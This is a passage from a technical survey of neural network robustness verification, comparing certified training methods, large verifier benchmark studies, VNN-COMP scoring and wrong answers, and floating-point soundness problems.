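| MNIST fully connected, ε = 0.3 | 74.0% | 80.8% | 6.8 points |
| FashionMNIST convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 6.8 points |
| SVHN convolutional, ε = 8/255 | 28.9% | 30.9% | 2.0 points |
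| CIFAR-10 convolutional, ε = 8/255 | 29.0% | 32.4% | 3.4 points |

The actual gain could be smaller because PGD may have missed some counterexamples. On the CROWN-trained convolutional MNIST network, the corresponding gap between CROWN and PGD is 14.1 points.

Newer training methods depend more on strong verifiers. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained a standard seven-layer convolutional network with several methods under the same conditions, then verified it with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations. Each cell gives the share of images certified, followed by the share that withstood attack.

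| Dataset and ε | Interval training | MTL-IBP | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26 / 98.27% | 98.37 / 98.44% | about 0 / 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 / 94.30% | 93.90 / 94.55% | about 0 / 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 / 56.10% | 64.41 / 67.69% | about 0 / 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 / 35.48% | 35.41 / 36.02% | about 0 / 35.93% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 / 19.84% | 27.73 / 28.49% | about 0 / 33.16% |

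MN-BaB decides almost every image on the interval-trained networks. On the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it leaves 3.3 percent of the images undecided. The zeros for PGD training are rough estimates because they come from only ten images per network. MN-BaB certified none of them within 1,000 seconds, but even if it could certify a fifth of all images in that time, it would fail on all ten about one time in nine.

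More verification time seems to matter little on certifiably trained networks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four training methods and compared the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy each could reach. On CIFAR-10, cutting α,β-CROWN's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left these combinations unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should train networks for fast verification instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

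### Choosing test networks

A verifier comparison should include normally trained, adversarially trained and certifiably trained networks, and report their results separately. An average over all three mostly depends on how many networks of each kind the benchmark contains. If one of the verifiers was used to compute a network's training loss, results on that network are biased towards that verifier and cannot show that the verifier is tighter in general.

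A benchmark should give more than the name of each test network's training method, because SABR and MTL-IBP can produce anything from an almost purely adversarial network to an almost purely interval-trained one, depending on their settings. It should also give the training radius, the accuracy on unperturbed images, and the results of plain intervals and of a strong attack. If intervals already certify nearly every image that withstands the attack, tests on that network cannot show which of two strong verifiers is tighter, though they can still identify a verifier that does worse than intervals, as the zonotope did above.

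Selecting networks can introduce a similar bias even if the training loss is neutral. Kaulen and colleagues searched for good settings by counting the images that intervals, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify, then ran α,β-CROWN only on the best networks. This reduces the computation needed for the search, but it can discard networks on which only a slower verifier succeeds. In their main experiments they also tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. Tuning on separate images gave consistently worse results, so published certified accuracies are probably too high. Verifier comparisons that use networks tuned on test images should use images that were not used for tuning.

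Certifiably trained networks are most useful for comparing strong verifiers when the test concentrates on images that fast methods cannot decide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists a benchmark named Challenging Certified Training. Under the competition's rules, a correct answer within the time limit earns the same points however long it takes, so an image that every verifier can decide in time does not help distinguish them.

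Adding more certifiably trained networks may provide less new information than expected. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks with different certified methods at ε = 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, they certified 9,180 on all six networks and 452 on none. If failures had been independent across networks, the expected numbers would have been 6,816 and 0. Only the remaining 368 images were certified on some networks but not others, so six such networks are far from six independent tests.

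## What large benchmark studies found

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a verifier, and its developers also chose the networks and the competing methods. Three larger studies mainly test verifiers that other groups built, and none found a verifier that was best on every kind of network. Their results also show that the number of instances a verifier solves can depend more on which networks its software supports, or how well it finds counterexamples, than on how tight its bounds are.

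### Which family works at which size

In a 2020 paper, Li and colleagues put more than 20 verification and training methods into one toolbox and compared their certified accuracy on image classifiers of different sizes. They later revised the paper, and its leaderboard covers peer-reviewed results up to August 2022.

Complete verifiers did best on small networks but took too long on larger ones. There, linear relaxations usually did best because the other methods were so loose that they certified almost no images. Even so, the certified accuracy of linear relaxations was well below the upper bound set by PGD attacks.

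The table ranks them by tightness, with higher numbers for tighter bounds. The third column lists the largest image dataset on which published work had certified inputs at a radius of at least 1/255.

| Family | Tightness rank | Largest dataset | Practical limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz constants | 1 | Tiny ImageNet | useful only if training keeps the constant small |
| Interval | 2 | Tiny ImageNet | very fast, but too loose on normally trained networks |
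| Zonotope | 3 | Tiny ImageNet | little use beyond about ten layers |
| CROWN and dual methods | 4 | Tiny ImageNet | networks of about 100,000 neurons, but little use beyond about ten layers |
| Triangle program | 5 | CIFAR-10 | hours to days per input on a typical CIFAR-10 network |
| SDP | 6 | CIFAR-10 | hours to a day on a network of about 1,000 neurons |
| Multi-neuron | 7 | CIFAR-10 | some networks of about 100,000 neurons |
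| Branch and bound | exact | CIFAR-10 | about 10,000 neurons and six layers, or 100,000 neurons with suitable training |

For networks without special training, complete verifiers perform better than linear relaxations up to around 10,000 neurons and six layers. Beyond that size, complete verifiers tend to run out of time, and linear relaxations perform better. On the largest networks, none of the tight methods finishes within a day per input. Interval arithmetic still runs, but it usually proves nothing useful.

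The ranking mixes the benchmark's own results with published experiments and theorems, so its order is not proven. It places Fast-Lin level with CROWN and above the zonotope, although Fast-Lin and the zonotope method DeepZ give identical bounds. It also places multi-neuron methods above SDP, although either can give the tighter bound, depending on the network.

The leaderboard lists the five highest certified accuracies in each setting. The next table shows the best entry for each family under ℓ∞ perturbations. A dash means the family is not in the top five. "Smooth layers" are designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

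| Verifier family | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 97.95% | 93.10% | – | 34.97% |
| CROWN and similar | 97.76% | 92.98% | 60.5% | 33.38% |
| Dual methods | 97.91% | – | – | – |
| Smooth layers | – | 93.20% | 54.12% | 40.06% |
| Randomized smoothing | – | – | 68.2% | – |

Interval arithmetic ranks low in tightness but leads in the first column because each entry pairs a verifier with a network trained to suit it. The leaderboard helps a user choose a combination of training and verification, but it can't show which verifier would do best on a given network.

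Some of these results are out of date. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* reached 64.4 percent, above the best deterministic entry in this study. The study includes GCP-CROWN but predates BICCOS, SDP-CROWN, Clip-and-Verify and partial multi-neuron relaxation. Li and colleagues advised against SDP methods because they took too long to run. That advice still makes sense for general SDP solvers, but SDP-CROWN is much faster on Euclidean perturbations.

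### Complete verifiers on 79 networks

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers taken from the verification literature. The study used 100 images per network and nine ℓ∞ radii from 0.004 to 0.04, and ran every verifier with its default settings, as a new user would. Each instance had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The five CPU verifiers had one processor core and 3 GB of memory per instance, and the other three ran on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

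Besides counting solved instances, the study measures each verifier's marginal contribution and Shapley value. The marginal contribution is the number of instances that only that verifier in the group solves. The Shapley value is the average number of solved instances the verifier adds, taken over every order in which the verifiers could join the group. This is equivalent to giving each solved instance one point and dividing it equally among the verifiers that solve it.

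For example, suppose verifier A solves eight of ten instances, B solves seven of the same eight, and C solves only the remaining two.

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C solves the fewest instances but has the largest marginal contribution. B solves seven but adds nothing for a user who already has A.

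König and colleagues found the same pattern. The table covers the 25 ReLU networks without max pooling for each dataset (2,500 instances) at ε = 0.012. Each percentage is a verifier's share of the total marginal contribution within the CPU or GPU group.

| Verifier | Main technique | MNIST solved | Share | CIFAR-10 solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSB (CPU) | branch and bound that tests possible splits first | 358 | 22% | 307 | 0% |
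| Marabou (CPU) | simplex algorithm inside a logic solver | 1,001 | 19% | 400 | 0% |
| Neurify (CPU) | back-substitution with the zonotope's lines | 871 | 25% | 915 | 75% |
| nnenum (CPU) | star sets, which generalize zonotopes | 1,754 | 17% | 76 | 5% |
| VeriNet (CPU) | linear bounds and a gradient-based attack | 1,799 | 16% | 841 | 20% |
| BaDNB (GPU) | dual bounds | 1,188 | 31% | 2,332 | 90% |
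| β-CROWN (GPU) | α-CROWN with split constraints | 2,247 | 0% | 1,828 | 3% |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | multi-neuron constraints | 2,103 | 69% | 1,639 | 7% |

On MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most instances but almost none that the other two GPU verifiers both missed. Among the five CPU verifiers, BaBSB solved only a fifth as many instances as VeriNet but had a larger share of the marginal contribution, at 22 percent. These shares can make small differences look large. The five CPU verifiers together solved 1,913 instances, only 114 more than VeriNet alone, so BaBSB's share represents at most about 30 instances.

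#### Why a weaker verifier can solve what others miss

A verifier with slow but tight bounds can solve few instances overall and still be the only one to solve some hard instances. Suppose verifier F takes 0.1 seconds per subproblem and verifier S, which has tighter bounds, takes 10. In an hour, F can process 36,000 subproblems and S can process 360. If an instance needs 5,000 subproblems with F's bounds and 1,000 with S's, only F finishes. If another needs 100,000 with F's bounds and 200 with S's, only S finishes. F solves more instances overall if those like the first are more common. A verifier with a low total can also be the only one to solve an instance because it splits in a different order or searches for counterexamples differently.

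Marabou may be a real example. Over all nine radii, it solved only 9,457 of the 22,500 MNIST instances, compared with VeriNet's 15,800, but it had 44 percent of the CPU group's marginal contribution. Its share rose steeply with ε. When König and colleagues counted only proofs of robustness, Marabou's share was even larger and VeriNet's fell sharply, so Marabou's unique results did not come mainly from finding counterexamples.

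A user can benefit from such differences by running several verifiers on each instance. When VeriNet and nnenum each got half of the hour, they solved 1,817 MNIST instances together, 18 more than VeriNet with the full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances, 48 more than Neurify alone. These gains of 1 percent and 5 percent are modest for verifiers that König and colleagues describe as strongly complementary.

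#### How little this shows about bounds

Much of the complementarity came from software compatibility problems. Neurify rejected the input format of 1,000 MNIST instances. BaDNB failed on 1,312, all because of errors rather than timeouts. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB's 90 percent share probably has a similar cause, since β-CROWN and MN-BaB each failed on hundreds of instances but timed out on only 20 and 31, respectively. These failures matter to users, but they are not evidence of loose bounds.

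The CIFAR-10 results mostly measure how well verifiers find counterexamples. Of the 2,364 instances the GPU verifiers solved between them, the network was not robust in 2,262, and only 102 required a proof of robustness. A verifier with a good attack could do very well on this set even if its bounds were poor.

MNIST is a better test because 2,180 of the 2,308 instances solved by the GPU group were proofs of robustness. But the set was too easy for β-CROWN, which solved all but two of the 2,249 instances it processed without an error. MN-BaB, which can tighten its bounds with multi-neuron constraints, solved fewer instances. This doesn't show that its bounds were looser, because it also had 50 more errors and 94 more timeouts than β-CROWN.

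To compare the bounds themselves, a study would have to change only the bound computation, as Chiu and colleagues did in α,β-CROWN.

#### Cost and activation functions

König and colleagues also gave every verifier the same budget for renting hardware. Their GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as their CPU machine, so the GPU verifiers got only 77 seconds per instance instead of an hour. They still solved nearly as many instances. On the MNIST ReLU instances, β-CROWN's total fell from 2,247 to 2,245 and MN-BaB's from 2,103 to 2,083. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB's total fell from 2,332 to 2,217. Most instances were either solved quickly or not solved even in an hour.

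The ranking changed for other activation functions. On 600 MNIST instances with tanh networks, VeriNet solved 556 and β-CROWN 319. With sigmoid networks, VeriNet solved 581 and β-CROWN 306. However, VeriNet solved no instances on the CIFAR-10 tanh and sigmoid networks.

### Instances with known answers

Neither of these studies can check every answer, because nobody knows whether an instance is robust if no verifier can solve it. If the only answer verifiers give is "robust", a benchmark usually has to trust it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem with VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds networks whose robustness is known in advance. Li and Nguyen (2025) instead make existing instances harder by making their neurons unstable, but they keep the original labels, including any mistakes.

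#### How the constructions work

One of the nine constructions makes the wrong class's score a convex function of the input. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so evaluating the corners gives the exact margin. The running example is a small case of this construction because y is convex. The triangle relaxation overestimates the maximum of y over the box.

Another construction uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. The pre-activations in each pair are 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t, where t ranges over [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, but their pre-activations sum to 0.2, so the larger activation is at least 0.1. The correct class's score is the minimum of this larger activation over all pairs, and every other class scores 0, so the true margin is at least 0.1.

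The study explains that a relaxation that treats the two neurons independently may let both activations be 0. This is true of interval arithmetic, but the triangle relaxation rules it out because each activation must be at least as large as its pre-activation. With one pair, the triangle's bound is exact. It can become loose when the network takes the minimum over several pairs, computing the minimum of r₁ and r₂ as r₁ − max(r₁ − r₂, 0). If two pairs depend on separate inputs, r₁ − r₂ ranges over [−1, 1], and the chord for this extra ReLU lowers the bound from 0.1 to −0.4.

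*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* tests five verifiers on 225 instances. The table shows how many each proved robust. A dash means the verifier could not process the network.

| Construction and number of instances | Why the network is robust | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive pairs, 14 | one neuron in each pair is always active | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
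| Exact radius, 31 | ε is below the radius found by MILP | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners, 22 | the worst input is a corner | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases, 46 | of two ReLUs with the same weights, the one with the larger bias is never smaller | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on the box, 5 | the first layers map the whole box to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting layers, 50 | each layer shrinks the perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
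| Linear attention, 18 | one input position always dominates | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Softmax attention, 17 | the output can't move far enough to change the class | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial network, 22 | a search finds no class boundary in the box | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN proved the most instances, 193, but PyRAT did better on exclusive pairs and NeuralSAT on instances near the exact radius. The 50 instances with contracting layers do not separate the verifiers at all.

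Some of the answers are more certain than others. For the polynomial networks, the study runs an optimizer from 50 random starting points and keeps the instance if no run comes close to a class boundary. Like a failed attack, this does not prove that the network is robust. The exact-radius labels depend on a MILP solver, which has numerical tolerances, and some of those instances use 99.99 percent of the computed radius. The other constructions have mathematical proofs.

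#### Wrong answers

The verifiers returned eight false claims that a network was not robust: five from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum. The study attributes many such errors to numerical tolerances. At 99.9 percent of the exact radius, for example, the true margin can be so small that a solver accepts a point as a counterexample even though the point slightly violates a constraint. These errors don't make a verifier unsound, and a user can catch many of them by running the network on the claimed counterexample.

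All 225 instances are robust, so a program that always answers "robust" would get a perfect score on them. The researchers therefore also built instances with a radius slightly larger than the exact one, which are not robust. One popular verifier, which they do not name, made the more dangerous error of declaring some of these robust.

The cause was a bug in how the verifier combined results for different classes. A network is not robust if any wrong class can get the highest score. The verifier's MILP step checked the classes in turn but returned only the last result. If class 1 could get the highest score but the last class could not, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

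#### What makes an instance hard

The constructions have adjustable settings, so the researchers could change one source of difficulty at a time. They tested α,β-CROWN on polynomial networks, with five instances per setting and a 300-second limit.

| Setting changed | Values | Instances proven out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
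| Degree of the polynomial | 16, 18, 20, 22 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Distance from the box to a known boundary point | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 5, 4, 1 |

Making these networks larger did not change the number of proofs, but making the class boundary more complicated or closer did. Successful runs averaged less than ten seconds in every setting. Instances were either solved quickly or hit the time limit, much as in the GPU results of König and colleagues. The exact counts are uncertain because each setting had only five instances, but the trends are clear.

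The study also describes each instance with five numbers: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds, the share of unstable neurons, the variety of gradients in the ball, and the number of inputs that strongly affect the margin. On a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 instances had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than those of the others. On the convolutional benchmark oval21, the margin depended on more than 1,000 inputs in seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove. A larger share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when only a few inputs strongly affected the margin.

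These patterns suggest where to look for improvements, but they don't establish causes. For the input-corner instances, the study reports that the number of inputs affecting the margin is close to 0, and it concludes that loose bounds alone make these instances hard. But under the study's formula, that number is close to 0 only if the sampled gradients almost vanish, and otherwise it is about 1 or more. Vanishing gradients would be surprising in the instances with steep slopes, so the measurement may be faulty there.

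### Why the studies disagree

| | Li and colleagues | König and colleagues | *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | image classifiers of several sizes | 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 225 constructed instances and 120 from two existing benchmarks |
| Perturbations | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | ℓ∞, nine radii | ℓ∞ |
| Methods | more than 20, complete and incomplete | eight complete verifiers | five verifiers |
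| Hardware | – | one CPU core, or one GTX 1080 Ti | server with 32 CPU cores |
| Time limit | more than a day per input counts as infeasible | 3,600 seconds | 600 seconds, or 360 for the existing benchmarks |
| Main measure | certified accuracy | solved instances and contribution to the group | correct answers and time |

Hardware probably explains part of the disagreement about individual verifiers. When König and colleagues gave Marabou a single core, it solved fewer than half as many CIFAR-10 instances as Neurify or VeriNet. On the 32-core server, it solved 20 of the 30 oval21 instances, more than any other verifier in the test. α,β-CROWN solved 15, but it ran without a GPU, which gives it much of its speed. The studies also used different networks and software versions.

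Benchmark results depend just as much on which networks a verifier's software supports. nnenum performed almost as well as the best CPU verifier on the MNIST networks in the study by König and colleagues, but it could not process six of the nine constructions in VeriStress-GT. A single total mixes how well a verifier performs on the networks it supports with how many networks it supports.

The sharpest disagreement is between König and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2022 verification competition and their own experiments. In the competition, β-CROWN was ahead of nearly every other GPU verifier on nearly every instance, but in their experiments BaDNB solved far more CIFAR-10 instances than β-CROWN. Tuning may explain the difference, because developers in the competition could adapt their verifiers to the benchmarks in advance, which would also have let them fix compatibility problems. König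 and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the benchmarks, since the competition used only 17 networks for this kind of problem. Judging by their error counts, compatibility seems to have been at least as important.

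## What the verification competitions show

VNN-COMP, the annual competition whose benchmarks appeared in earlier sections, is the broadest regular comparison of verifiers. α,β-CROWN won it in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The competition scores whole programs, though, and the bounds are only one part of each.

### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images for one classifier. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to at most six hours.

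The organizers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chooses its tool's settings and one of three machines. One machine has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two each have fewer cores and a GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and a negative total counts as 0. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore matters as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no points for speed, and the organizers measure each tool's start-up time only to adjust the time limits.

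The teams vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the others form the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

### The leading tools

The table shows the top six tools in the 2026 regular track, as Ladner and colleagues report them. The last column summarizes the developers' descriptions of their tools.

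| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong answers | How it computes bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | CROWN and α-CROWN, with split constraints and cutting planes; MILP on smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and optimized slopes; MILP |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | several kinds of zonotope |
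| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 | abstraction of the network inside a logic solver; linear programs |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 | star sets, first approximate and then exact where possible |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 | zonotopes |

Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came within 3 percent of the winner's score. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly by combining known methods.

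α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its team had proposed seven of the 24, which could have favoured the tool, but the three on which it didn't come first or tie were all among those seven.

The competition began in 2020, and the organizers standardized the file formats and hardware in 2021. König and colleagues' reanalysis showed that β-CROWN was already among the leading GPU verifiers in 2022. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) observed in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. The organizers reached the same conclusion in 2025 and 2026.

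| Year | Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, 1200.0 | PyRAT, 1000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 |
| 2025 | 16 | α,β-CROWN, 1566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | PyRAT, 1228.4 |
| 2026 | 24 | α,β-CROWN, 2344.0 | Vibecheck, 2278.6 | PyRAT, 1813.6 |

The gap between first and second place shrank from 17 percent of the maximum score in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025 and 3 percent in 2026. Easy benchmarks may explain part of this. In 2026, for example, nine tools solved all 60 instances of linearizenn, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft.

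### Why a score does not rank bounds

A tool can earn points by finding counterexamples, without computing any bounds. Counterexamples made up 37 percent of α,β-CROWN's correct answers in 2026. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, for scores of 100 and 61.1. The 38.9-point difference is more than half of α,β-CROWN's overall lead of 65.4 points.

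When a tool proves a property, the score doesn't show which part of the tool proved it. α,β-CROWN may have needed only one pass of CROWN, or it may have optimized the slopes, added cutting planes, split the problem many times or called a MILP solver.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen submitted as a baseline, comes closest of the entries to isolating the bounds. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail, without ever splitting. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, 27 percent as many. The share varied widely between benchmarks.

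| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| malbeware (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 |
| dist_shift (distorted digits) | 53 | 64 |
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 54 | 139 |
| safenlp (sentence classifiers) | 161 | 418 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 14 | 59 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 26 | 194 |
| cifar100 (images) | 0 | 127 |
| tinyimagenet (images) | 0 | 139 |

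The last two rows contain zeros largely because the α,β-CROWN team made these benchmarks harder by removing the instances that CROWN alone could prove. The total of 27 percent therefore understates how often back-substitution is enough on ordinary problems. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so it may have run out of time on some of the larger networks.

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh everything else in a tool's score. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that attacks tend to miss, five tools proved the same number of properties but had very different scores.

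| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 | 39.6 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples than Vibecheck but finished behind it because of a single wrong answer. Among the five tools with 14 proofs, the scores depend only on the search for counterexamples and on mistakes. SuperSimple proved 11 properties without splitting.

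The safenlp benchmark had a similar effect on the overall ranking.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 10,800 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 10,470 | 96.9 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 8,230 | 76.2 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 |

On this benchmark, NeuralSAT proved slightly more properties than PyRAT and more than twice as many as SuperSimple, but it scored 0. If it had answered "unknown" on the 86 instances it got wrong, it would have scored 89.2, and its total would have been 1814.7, just enough to take third place from PyRAT.

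A tool's total score also depends on how many kinds of network it can process. Bright, a GPU verifier for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, came seventh with 1000.5 points from 11 benchmarks. NNV came fifth with 1149.5 points from 19 benchmarks, but scored about 811 on the 11 that Bright's points came from.

The results are good evidence that GPU bound propagation with branch and bound is the best approach to these tasks under these rules. They don't show that α,β-CROWN computes the tightest bounds in a single pass. α-CROWN alone is still subject to the single-neuron ceiling, and the full tool can win with looser bounds if it computes them fast enough. The competition also provides no direct evidence about semidefinite relaxations, because no 2026 team mentioned using one.

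### Wrong answers that nobody catches

The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

This allows a tool to do well without sound bounds. SobolBox samples inputs and uses optimization to search for the output's extremes. The range it finds lies inside the true range, so it can miss a violation. Its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, the organizers credited it with 1,122 proven properties in 2025, more than PyRAT's 1,074, and it tied for first place on two benchmarks in 2026.

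Unsound verifiers are especially hard to detect on a benchmark without known counterexamples. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark removed every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts had succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Brix and colleagues report that in 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on this benchmark. Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

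In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the same benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result could be correct, but there is reason to doubt it, because ACT proved only 35 properties on cifar100, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Discarding ACT's result would have raised α,β-CROWN's total to 2382.5 without changing the order of the tools.

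The 2026 counts of wrong answers were:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, CORA | 1 each |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 |

These numbers combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they do not measure unsound bounds alone. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. In 2024, NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. NeuralSAT finished last that year with a score of 0, then came second in 2025. A count of 0 errors is weak evidence of soundness, since it means only that no other tool exposed a mistake.

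### Counterexamples at the edge of a property

Checking a counterexample is harder when the output lies very close to the limit. In 2025, the organizers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of results, one that requires an exact violation and one that allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

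| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The organizers accept more counterexamples when they allow a tolerance, and each additional one can cause another tool's proof to be marked wrong. The change also swapped NNV and nnenum in the ranking.

A tolerance can even make a true property look false. Suppose the property in the running example is that y stays below 2.00005. This is true because the maximum of y is 2. But if the checker allows x₁ to go slightly past its limit, to 1.0001, y reaches 2.0002 and the checker accepts a false counterexample.

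The 2026 rule prevents this by requiring the input to stay exactly within its limits. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, they accept the counterexample and penalize every tool that claimed a proof. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, as y = 2 does here, they penalize neither the tool that found the input nor the tools that claimed a proof.

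Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened. On an extended-track benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. So α,β-CROWN claimed a proof on at least one instance where Vibecheck claimed a counterexample, and neither tool lost points.

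### Why a tight bound can be unsound in floating point

Theorems about relaxations assume real arithmetic, but computers usually round the result of every operation. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, while 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) equals 0, because −10⁸ + 1 rounds to −10⁸.

Rounding can also change the shape of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

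This can make a proof wrong in two ways. The first is rounding inside the verifier, which is most likely to invalidate tight bounds. In the running example, the exact upper bound on y is 2. If a method computes this bound but rounding turns it into 1.9999999, the verifier will report a false bound as proven. A similar error in CROWN's bound of 3 would leave it valid, because it would still be far above the true maximum. A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, which makes them slightly looser.

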